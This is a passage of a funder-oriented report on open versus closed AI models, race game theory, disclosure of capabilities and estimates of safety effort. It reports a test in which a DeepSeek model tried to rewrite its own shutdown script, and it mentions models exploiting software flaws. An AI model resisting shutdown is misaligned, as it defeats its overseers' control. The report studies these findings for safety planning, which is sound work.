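| Epoch AI | Cyberattack skills, October 2026 | 6–7 |

The four-month estimate of the lag between open and closed models is probably too low. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. If catching up requires a higher score, the lag rises to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. And closed developers don't always release their best models, so the real lag is larger still.

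A lag of only a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found in June that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, but the best closed model had already reached 60. On the harder version of the index introduced in October, the rough calculation given earlier puts the best models with released weights about thirteen months behind.

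The lag of open models behind closed ones shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability averaged three months before October 2025 and rose to four in early 2026. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyberattack skills fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 in July 2026. AISI warned that this fall did not show whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models had made in April.

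Kimi K3 was the most serious challenge to the idea of a stable gap. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that ten weeks later, Kimi K3 passed the model that had been Anthropic's best until June on a general ranking. But that ranking did not measure cyberattack skills, and Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months is still within Amodei's range, so Kimi K3's ranking doesn't show that the cyber gap has closed.

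### American and Chinese policy

American policy favours open weights. In August 2026 the White House told AI companies about a framework for testing advanced models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026) reported that the framework would not cover open models. The testing is voluntary, and the White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Hess (*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, 2026).

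A group of technology companies argued in July that early restrictions on open-weight models would weaken competition and send users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*).

The exemption means that the review misses the releases that are hardest to correct, since a developer can withdraw a dangerous closed model but not open weights that others have already downloaded. This may matter little in practice while American open models are well behind the frontier. Open models could also face review later if their abilities improve sharply, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

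The United States has not banned Chinese open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures, including bans on government purchases and technical defences against distillation. These may slow Chinese developers or reduce their sales, but people who have already downloaded the weights will still have them.

Chinese policy is less settled. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Later that month, President Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open source. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes that Xi called for security and control in the same speech, and concludes that China has not decided how to balance these with openness.

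Cheung and Wang expect a three-level system in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. DeepSeek has already adopted something similar. Under a policy it published on 3 December, approval to offer a model online no longer counts as approval to release the weights, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company will compare each candidate for release with the strongest open model and leading closed ones. This makes a delay more likely for an unusually capable model, although DeepSeek says it will keep releasing weights.

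### Why release is permanent, and what that means for a forecast

A developer can't take back downloaded copies of a model, and anyone who runs a copy privately can leave out safeguards such as the provider's filters. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that in a test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 percent of the time with them.

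People can already misuse open models in dangerous ways. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Even if Z.ai now decided that releasing the model was a mistake, people could still use their copies for this.

A forecast must therefore separate the level of open capability, which can rise but not fall, from the lag between open models and the best closed ones. If every developer stopped releasing weights today, a six-month lag would grow to about eighteen months over the next year, but the attacks that open models already enable would still be possible.

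One release is also enough to raise the level for everyone. Suppose each of five developers has a 20 percent chance of releasing a certain dangerous capability. If they decide independently, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one releases it. If one government decides for all five, that chance could be as low as 20 percent. A funder should therefore ask how closely linked the developers' decisions are, as well as how open each company seems.

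### From openness to probabilities

A funder can divide the possibilities for the next two or three years by how far the best open-weight model lags behind the best closed model. The frontier is closed if the lag is more than a year, open if the lag is less than a month or the open-weight model is ahead, and intermediate if the lag is in between.

Most current estimates fall in the middle range, but Chinese policy could change that. The next table assumes a 40 percent chance that Beijing will seriously restrict the release of frontier weights. The other figures are also judgements, and a reader who disagrees can replace them and recalculate the last column.

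| Probability (%) | If Beijing restricts release | If it does not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier | 60 | 15 | 33 |
| Open models some months behind | 37 | 70 | 57 |
| Open frontier | 3 | 15 | 10 |

Each overall figure is 40 percent of the first column plus 60 percent of the second. Even with Chinese restrictions, the frontier might not be closed, because American or European developers could still release strong models. Without restrictions, it could still be closed if the leaders widen their lead or the Chinese companies choose to earn more from closed models. An open frontier is unlikely because the leaders keep the weights of their best models private, but Kimi K3 came close enough to the frontier in July that the probability is not near zero.

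These probabilities describe general ability over the whole period. A funder worried about one dangerous skill should start from the lag for that skill. If a closed model gains a new cyberattack ability today and the six-to-seven-month lag holds, defenders have until about June 2027, when an open model would have it too. They have less time if the closed model's safeguards fail.

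## Deciding what rivals should know about each other's progress

Formal models differ on whether news of a developer's progress makes a race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers are safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes it harder for two firms to hold back together. The question has become urgent because the leading companies now have AI models much stronger than the ones they sell.

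### Why a close second makes the leader take risks

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the risk when developers know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas for two developers. As before, µ is the importance of capability relative to corner-cutting, and e is how much developers mind losing.

| Probability of disaster (%) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
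|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| µ = 10, e = 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| µ = 2, e = 0.2 | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0 | 56 | 42 |

A developer that knows its own capability can learn that it is weak, and a weak developer takes risks because its carelessness matters only if it wins. A developer that knows nothing about its capability has no reason to think it is weak.

When everyone's capability is known, the danger comes from a close second. Suppose the leader's capability is ∆ higher than its rival's, and the leader chooses safety level s. To overtake, the rival must cut its own safety to just below s − ∆, which is then roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. The rival will overtake unless (1 − e)s is at least as large as s − ∆, so the highest safety level the leader can afford is:

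s = ∆/e, or complete safety if ∆ is at least e

With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader sets its safety level at only 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. The rival never wins, but the leader takes this risk because more caution could let the rival win.

Low enmity can reverse the order of the last two columns. At e = 0.2, a lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety, because the rival would rather see the leader succeed than take a large risk to beat it. Low enmity helps less when developers know only their own capability. The very weakest developers almost never win, so they take large risks even if they hardly mind losing, and slightly stronger developers then take fewer precautions to stay ahead of them. At µ = 2, the order reverses when e falls below about 0.29.

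If capability matters a lot, sharing the information is more dangerous even at low enmity. At µ = 10 and e = 0.2, the risk is 0.5 percent when each developer knows only its own capability and 2 percent when both know everything. The risk is higher with shared information because a disaster then requires only that the developers be close in capability, rather than that both be weak.

Companies now test their own models constantly, so they already know their own progress. The remaining choice is whether to tell rivals. In the table, telling them can raise the risk by 8 percentage points or lower it by 14.

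### When it helps to learn that one is far behind

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the 2013 model, so the higher score no longer always wins. In their race between two states, k is a state's performance, meaning its capability minus its safety level. State 1 wins with probability:

P = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, either developer has a 50 percent chance of winning. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning at m = 6 and an 88 percent chance at m = 20.

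Revealing capabilities has opposite effects in this model, depending on how close the states are. States that learn they are nearly level take fewer precautions in order to win, but states that learn they are far apart compete less, because the weaker one can see that taking slightly more risk would not let it catch up. If the weaker state knew only its own capability, it might gamble on its rival being weak too.

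The value of m determines which effect is larger. In a high-enmity example plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, revealing capabilities reduces the risk when m is below about 6 and increases it above that. Cutting corners changes the odds of winning most when two states are evenly matched, so making the race less decisive reduces corner-cutting more among close rivals than among weak states that can't see each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capability suits the early stages of research, when success is largely luck, and that secrecy is safer near the end.

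The paper illustrates the model with historical examples. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States hurried its own satellite programme, which was then only four months from launching a satellite. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. Argentina and Brazil, which can see how far behind the nuclear powers they are, have not tried to catch up.

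Their missile example is less convincing. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might not have rushed if it had known the truth. But by 1961 it had learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and it still built more than 1,000 by 1965.

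It is also unclear whether an AI company that learned it was far behind would give up. It might instead copy the leader's methods or wait for the leader to make a mistake, as Google's recovery in September showed. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players who were behind did not consistently become more careful.

### How a delay helps a cheat

Fudenberg and Koh study secrecy between two firms that could both hold back. Each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag L, the time between developing a capability and deploying it. While they hold back, both advance at the speed of safety research, g. A firm that secretly goes at full speed gains 1 − g on its rival per unit of time, so it leads by L(1 − g) when the rival can first respond. The rival may then race too, but the firm that cheated keeps its lead and earns extra profit from it until a disaster happens.

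If the hazard is below the lower limit described earlier, the firms won't hold back, however short the lag is. If it is above the upper limit, they can hold back however long the lag is. Between the limits, they can hold back only if the lag is no longer than a certain maximum. The next table gives that maximum, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas for a constant hazard with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. These values put the limits at 0.5 and 1.

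| Hazard | Longest lag that allows restraint | Lead a cheat could build in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.30 |

More patient firms can tolerate a longer lag. At a hazard of 0.75, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 1.5 raises the longest lag that allows restraint from 0.27 to 0.63. But racing remains an equilibrium at every lag in this part of the model, so prompt disclosure makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it.

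Faster news can also backfire. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can't restart, and its rival notices only after a random delay. If the average delay is long enough, racing until disaster becomes self-enforcing, because a firm that stops falls behind a rival that hasn't noticed yet. Shortening the delay helps overall, but it also means each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

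In one of their examples, each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational enough to stop. If news takes more than 2.3 units of time on average, both can stop on a common date, because waiting for proof would be worse than stopping. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each prefers to wait for the other to stop, so both race on. If it takes less than about 0.6 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival would soon follow. The problem of both waiting arises only when trust is very low. With the other values unchanged, it disappears once each firm thinks there is at least a 12 percent chance that its rival is rational.

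### The gap between internal and public models in 2026

The lag in these models also exists in practice. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources described a debate over unreleased models at the two companies that are far more powerful than their public ones. In one result that is already public, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

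These accounts don't show how many months of progress are hidden from rivals, and the lag could grow. Mills reports that people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If either company did so, its rivals might never see how far it had got.

OpenAI has started to reveal more about its progress. In November its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published a chart of the company's record on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He admitted that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considered shared safety measures urgent enough to justify it. The chart includes an internal model, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called such transparency rare for a closed company.

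Outsiders learned a lot from the figures. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. But OpenAI took the test data from its own code, so rivals can't easily put their models on the same chart.

A common measure would need test data that every company could use but none could train on. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Tenobrus of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing. Tenobrus still thought it much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

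### Why the models disagree

The models' results differ because developers can respond to news of a rival's progress in different ways. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each developer chooses its precautions once and no agreement is possible, so a leader that learns its rival is close can protect its position only by taking more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose repeatedly, and each can hold back on condition that the other does. News of a rival's progress then lets a firm respond to cheating, and a firm that expects a quick response has less reason to cheat.

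Telling rivals about one's progress is a poor idea in an all-out race between close competitors, but a good one if it makes restraint possible. The three leading companies are close in the public rankings and seem to be racing, so a company that simply announced its internal progress today would probably make matters worse.

A rough calculation shows how likely developers must be to hold back for disclosure to reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose two developers know only their own capabilities and the chance of disaster is 33 percent, as in the first row of the first table. If they tell each other their capabilities and keep racing, the chance rises to 42 percent. Suppose it falls to 10 percent, an invented figure, if disclosure leads them to hold back. Disclosure then reduces the overall risk if the chance that they hold back is more than about 26 percent.

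That calculation combines two models that are not fully compatible. Neither model covers firms that have unequal, hidden capabilities and can also agree to hold back if the other does, even though this combination is close to the real situation.

Companies can avoid part of the conflict by limiting what they reveal. To respond to cheating, a company needs to know that its rival has broken the agreed limit, but not the rival's exact capability. An inspector could confirm that each company was within the limit and reveal nothing else. If the arrangement collapsed, the companies would know less about how close they were to each other than if they had shared their exact capabilities.

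### Telling rivals, a regulator or the public

Disclosure to rivals is most useful when it is mutual and tied to a promise to hold back. A funder could pay for a common measure of progress, or for outside evaluators who work inside companies and see models before release. Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example of such an evaluator and point out that this kind of access shortens the lag. A funder has little reason to help one company advertise its lead, unless luck still largely decides the race and the rival is so far behind that the news would discourage it.

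*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a company that finds a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn people who could defend against it. Such findings are more common in advanced projects, so even a warning without performance figures suggests that the company is ahead, and a rival may speed up in response. The most advanced companies have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. If a company instead reports the finding confidentially to a regulator, the regulator can act on it without alerting rivals.

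In Ding's numerical example, the rival speeds up after 61 percent of public warnings, and only 18 percent of advanced companies with a dangerous finding report it. Adding a confidential channel cuts the first figure to 8 percent and raises the second to 31 percent. Advanced companies can now report privately, so if rivals still sped up after most public warnings, only less advanced companies would issue them, and speeding up would not be worthwhile. Accident risk falls by more than six times as much as it does without the channel, but still by only 0.16 percentage points.

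These results assume that rivals never learn of the confidential reports. They support paying for secure reporting systems and for technical staff at the regulator who can understand the reports and organise a defence. They also count against a law requiring companies to publish every dangerous finding. In the example, a rival would speed up after every compulsory report, because advanced companies could no longer stay silent and each report would be stronger evidence of progress.

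A company's rivals learn whatever it tells the public. OpenAI has said that it began working on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But defenders and voters need some information. When Anthropic announced in April that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, it also launched a project to help defenders repair them. Rendall and colleagues write that the secrecy of a race makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

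Public warnings should therefore describe the danger and what people can do about it, and where possible leave out general performance scores, some of which Anthropic's announcement included. Funders should also be careful about rewarding companies for public warnings. In Ding's model, a company that would itself suffer in an accident, and gets no reward for speaking, warns the public only when this lowers the risk. A large enough reward can lead it to warn even when this raises the risk. In the example, public warnings do more harm than good if they make the rival speed up more than 75 percent of the time.

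The public can also wait longer than a regulator for some details, such as how to exploit an unrepaired flaw. This delay does not give a cheat extra time if evaluators promptly tell rivals about any breach of an agreed limit.

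## Estimating how much safety work will be done

The value of a grant or an extra safety team depends on S, the safety effort that would happen without it. Nobody publishes a figure for S. A funder can estimate it from staff numbers, computing power, donations and company ratings, but each of these covers only part of the work and is based on a different definition of safety.

### Staff and computing power

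About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, roughly 600 of them on technical research and 500 on governance, policy and advocacy. These estimates are based on organisations' team pages, LinkedIn profiles, research output and a good deal of guesswork. They exclude people who work on safety only part of the time. They include only 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind, although the real number is probably above 40. Revisions have repeatedly raised the figures for earlier years, so the true technical total for 2025 could be 50 to 100 percent higher.

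The number of technical safety staff has grown by about 21 percent a year. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or 78 percent a year. Many of those employees do no research, but safety staff have probably become a smaller share of the industry's workforce.

Companies rarely help outsiders check such counts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's twice-yearly rating of AI companies, surveyed companies on how many full-time technical staff worked on safety research. Five companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Z.ai's team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's safeguards. OpenAI listed eight areas of work but didn't say how many people worked in any of them.

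Companies disclose even less about computing power. OpenAI has pledged 20 percent of its computing power to long-term safety research. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' policies, notes that the pledge doesn't define how to measure the 20 percent, what period it covers or how anyone could verify it. The period matters because 20 percent of a company's computing power today will be only 5 percent of its total in a year if the total doubles every six months, as Gan assumes. Gan's own figure of 5 percent for safety is also an assumption.

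Publications give an indirect check on how much safety work developers do. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* finds that safety's share of published research has fallen steadily at Anthropic and risen slightly at Google DeepMind. But Anthropic may have started to publish more about its products, which would lower safety's share even if its safety work had not shrunk.

### Donations and public money

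Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from a charitable funding platform, lists 13 philanthropic funders. The table totals the bulletin's figures as of November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 |
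| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Both totals count some money twice, because some funders give through others. The largest row, for Coefficient Giving, also depends on what is included. Its database lists $324 million of grants in 2025 from its fund for advanced AI, while the organisation says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field. The table's $409 million also includes a fund for global catastrophic risks of all kinds, and the $1 billion expected in 2026 has the same broad scope.

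The increase in 2026 is partly a forecast. For example, the OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience, but had not published a list of them by November. Even so, if donations roughly triple while the number of researchers grows by a fifth, experienced people will become scarcer than money. An extra dollar would then buy less than it did in 2025, except where it pays for something researchers lack, such as computing power.

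Government spending is hard to add to these totals. The British AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of more than £27 million, and its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and two of the smaller funders in the table. Treating the whole fund as public money would count the private gifts twice.

### What company ratings measure

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ in the existential safety part of the rating.

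Seven outside experts assigned the grades using 37 indicators. Ten of these concern how much information a company shares, and only two are directly about safety research. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's survey. A company that did a lot of safety work quietly could therefore score below one that did less and published it. Anthropic's score is about four times xAI's, but this doesn't show that it does four times as much safety work.

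The institute also campaigns on the subject it rates. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said when the grades came out that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grades are still useful for following one company over time, because the indicators change little between editions.

### How pressure for speed affects the total

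Rendall and colleagues expect an all-out race to superintelligence to divert time and resources from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites the closure of safety teams at major AI companies as a sign that developers are already spending less on safety. The closures don't necessarily show this, since a company can close a team and move its members to other teams.

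Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for investors is more recent evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. It will accept evaluators inside the company, but it wants any further slowdown to apply across the industry. Companies write prospectuses to reassure investors, so this one may understate what Anthropic would give up for safety.

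A race can reduce safety's share of a company's resources without reducing the amount safety receives. If a company doubles its computing power and cuts safety's share from 10 to 6 percent, safety work gets 20 percent more computing power than before. A forecast of S should therefore combine a forecast of the share with a forecast of the company's growth.

### Repeating the same work, or waiting for someone else to do it

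More developers do not always produce more safety knowledge. Suppose three developers can each test four of ten promising ideas for making AI safer. If they all pick the same four, their twelve projects test only four ideas. If each picks at random, they test about eight on average. If they divide the list, they can test all ten and repeat two.

Some repetition is worth funding, because a second team can catch the first team's mistakes. Each developer also has to test its own models, whatever its rivals have done with theirs. But a funder who adds up developers' budgets for research that applies to every model will overestimate S. Secrecy makes the overestimate larger, since developers can't avoid repeating work they don't know about.

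Publication reduces repetition but gives each developer a reason to wait. Suppose a safety study costs 5 and, once published, is worth 10 to every developer. A single developer would do the study and gain 5. If there are n developers and they decide at the same time, each would prefer that somebody else pay. Let q be the probability that a developer waits. In the equilibrium where they all behave alike, waiting is worth exactly as much as acting:

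10 × (1 − q^(n−1)) = 10 − 5, so q^(n−1) = 0.5

The chance that nobody does the study is q^n, which is 25 percent with two developers and 42 percent with five. The larger group is less likely to get the study done, even though it would gain a total of 50 from it, compared with 20 for the smaller group. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

Real developers can talk to each other, and a large one may have enough at stake to do safety work alone. Publishing can also help developers attract staff and build their reputation. The shortage of safety work is likely to be worst for expensive studies that help everyone but bring little credit to the company that does them.

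### What a shorter timetable takes away

More time for safety research reduces the hazard even if budgets stay the same. In Gan's model, a year of research at the 5 percent share cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36 percent of what it would otherwise have been. Eighteen months, the length of the race, cuts it to 21 percent, and the 69 months available under a common rule cut it to less than 0.3 percent.

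Gan also assumes that three quarters of the total hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, which developers cover in the last three months of the 18-month race. Research that takes 18 months to finish would therefore miss nearly all the hazard it was meant to reduce.

Gan may exaggerate the loss. In the model, AI makes capability research ten times as productive by the end of the transition, while safety research stays as productive as before. If AI systems also became good at safety research, and people could trust the results, the last few months would be worth much more.

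### Why safer developers may go faster

Extra safety work can lead developers to race faster, which cancels part of the benefit. As described earlier, requiring three racing developers to raise the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 percent. One reason is that they also raise the share they spend on capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves none for customers.

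The same thing happens when safety research becomes more productive while the safety share stays the same. The table compares the risk if developers keep their original speed with the risk after they adjust it.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at the original speed (%) | Computing power spent on capability research after adjusting (%) | Risk after adjusting (%) | Part of the gain lost (%) |
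|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75 | 50 | 75 | – |
| 1.25 times | 63 | 61 | 66 | 26 |
| 1.5 times | 51 | 78 | 59 | 34 |
| Twice | 32 | 95 | 44 | 29 |

A racing developer in the model accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. When safety research improves, a month of learning removes a larger fraction of the remaining hazard, but there is less hazard left to remove. Starting from Gan's baseline, the second effect is larger, so another month of delay reduces the hazard by less. Developers therefore speed up until another month would again reduce it by 8.3 points or until they run out of computing power. In the last row they have run out, which limits how much of the safety gain they can undo by speeding up.

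The effect depends on the starting point. If safety research is only three quarters as productive as in the baseline, developers also go as fast as they can, because they learn too little from a month of waiting.

The size of the offset depends on the model's fixed assumptions. For example, customers bring in no money during the race, so developers lose nothing by ceasing to serve them. A real company would hesitate to do that and would probably speed up less. For the same reason, the model can't predict how much safety work companies will choose to do. If developers in the model could choose, they would move all the computing power that serves customers into safety, which a real company is unlikely to do.

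In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold back together, and they become more willing to do so when safety research advances faster. Developers in Gan's model do not have that option. A funder should therefore discount the benefit of better safety research by roughly a quarter to a third if they expect the race to continue, but not if they expect developers to hold back.

The discount may soon matter in practice. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that asks for internal controls, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord doesn't limit the speed of development, so Gan expects developers to race as hard as before and, if the audits make safety research more productive, to cancel part of the gain.

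### When richer developers are safer

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each developer more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can raise or lower the chance that AGI is catastrophic, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size described earlier.

The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few developers, because they can spend more on safety as well as on capability. A likely reason is that each developer expects to gain from AGI, so protecting that gain is worth some of the new money. When the number of developers is above the critical size, they expect to lose from AGI but can't prevent it. Extra resources bring the bad outcome closer, and winning is the only compensation, so they spend more of the money on speed.

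A gift of computing power to a developer could therefore increase safety effort in one setting and danger in another. The model doesn't show whether three or four leading developers are above or below the critical size. A funder who can't estimate that size should avoid gifts that the developer could use for either safety or capability research. Even a gift restricted to safety may free the developer's own computing power for capability research.

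### What outsiders can add when weights are open

Open weights let people do safety research without a developer's permission. Outsiders can examine a model's internal workings, retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, and run as many tests as they can afford. With a closed model, they depend on the access its owner allows. For example, Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators of Gemini 3.1 Pro still had usage limits, though higher ones than ordinary customers had.

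Concordia AI's shutdown test of a DeepSeek model and Epoch AI's finding about GLM-5.3's cyberattack skills, both described earlier, are recent examples of such research. Releasing a model's weights can also lead its developer to do more testing. OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss model on dangerous biological and cyber tasks to see how much harm a determined user could do with it, but did no such training with GPT-5.5, whose weights it keeps private.

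Outside research is also limited because the best open models are months behind the closed ones. A finding about an open model may not apply to a stronger closed model that behaves differently.

Bostrom worries that openness in general helps capability research more than safety research. Safety researchers already publish much of their work, so they gain less when everyone becomes more open. Suppose advanced AI and the method for controlling it would each take 60 months to develop. If openness makes capability research 20 percent faster and safety research 5 percent faster, the AI takes 50 months and the method about 57, so the AI arrives about seven months before the method is ready.

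Bostrom expects openness to have a modest effect on the speed of AI development. His argument applies better to published methods and code than to weights, which help rivals less. Releasing the weights of a model well behind the frontier probably adds more to safety research than to the leaders' capability research. The main drawback is misuse, which has to be considered separately.

### When customers and courts reward safety

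Competition can also increase safety work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for many kinds of accident, fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in safety, because a safer product is often a better one. For example, a model that invents facts or obeys instructions hidden in a web page is unsafe and hard to sell. Fortune makes a similar point about Anthropic, whose research on making models follow people's intentions also matters to its business customers.

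The three companies with the best safety grades also have the three strongest public models. This is consistent with safety helping to attract customers, but the richest developers may just be able to afford both safety work and strong models. Caution can also lose customers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

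The market rewards safety work least when it prevents rare catastrophes, because customers can't easily tell a model with a one in a thousand chance of disaster from one with a one in a hundred chance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that companies neglect research into such risks and cites reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

Liability only partly closes the gap between developers' incentive to reduce risk and society's, because owners can lose no more than their company is worth and no court could award damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $1 billion. They would refuse to pay $2 billion to remove the risk, although removing it would be worth five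 times that to society.

A funder can expect companies to pay for work on faults that customers notice quickly, whether or not anyone donates. Work on deception that appears only in unusual conditions, or on controlling systems much more capable than today's, is more likely to depend on outside funding.

### Turning the measures into a forecast

If the number of technical staff was 600 in 2025 and keeps growing by 21 percent a year, it will reach about 1,060 in 2028. If the true number in 2025 was 1,200 and growth rises to 35 percent, it will reach about 2,950. A range of 1,000 to 3,000 is a reasonable starting estimate for the whole field in 2028.

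A narrower count is more useful for a single decision. Suppose 100 people now study a problem and their number grows by 21 percent each year. They will do about 367 person-years of work over three years. If a race means that only the next 18 months matter, the total falls to about 160, and if half of that repeats other work, about 80 person-years of distinct work remain.

A grant that pays a company for 20 more researchers over those 18 months adds 30 person-years of safety work if the company keeps its own researchers on safety and the new work doesn't repeat what others are doing. If the company moves ten of its own researchers to other projects, the grant adds only 15, and fewer still if some of the new work is duplicated. Before paying, a funder should ask how many people the company plans to hire with its own money, and make the grant conditional on the company following that plan.

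## Matching safety work to the setting

A funder who has a view of the setting can judge which safety work would remain useful there by checking how long a measure delays a developer, how much it reduces performance, how many developers must adopt it, and whether it still works on model weights that anyone can alter.

### Delay

Only a leader more than six months ahead has time for Bostrom's six-month control method. The work has to be done after the system is built because it may depend on details of the finished system. Bostrom argues that in a close race, a leader that pauses to do this work may lose its lead to a less careful developer, and with it any influence over what happens next.

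At the rough rate of progress given earlier, about two points a month on the Intelligence Index, a developer that waited six months would lose 12 points of progress. Anthropic was four points ahead of third-placed Google in November 2026, so on public scores it could wait about two months before Google drew level.

Developers can shorten a delay by doing part of the work in advance. Suppose researchers can design and rehearse the method on earlier models, leaving only two months of work for the end. If leads of one, three, eight and twelve months are equally likely, the leader has time for the original method in half of the cases and for the shortened one in three quarters. A funder who expects a short lead should pay for that preparation now.

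Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, matches safety plans to the time available. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, and US government action might provide one to three. A leading company acting alone would have two to nine months, the length of its lead. With almost no support from management, a small team inside the company would have to work with limited computing power. Research that needs five years is worth funding for the ten-year plan but hardly worth funding for the others.

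So far companies have accepted short delays. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in August in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold afterwards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not join the pause, saying its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one.

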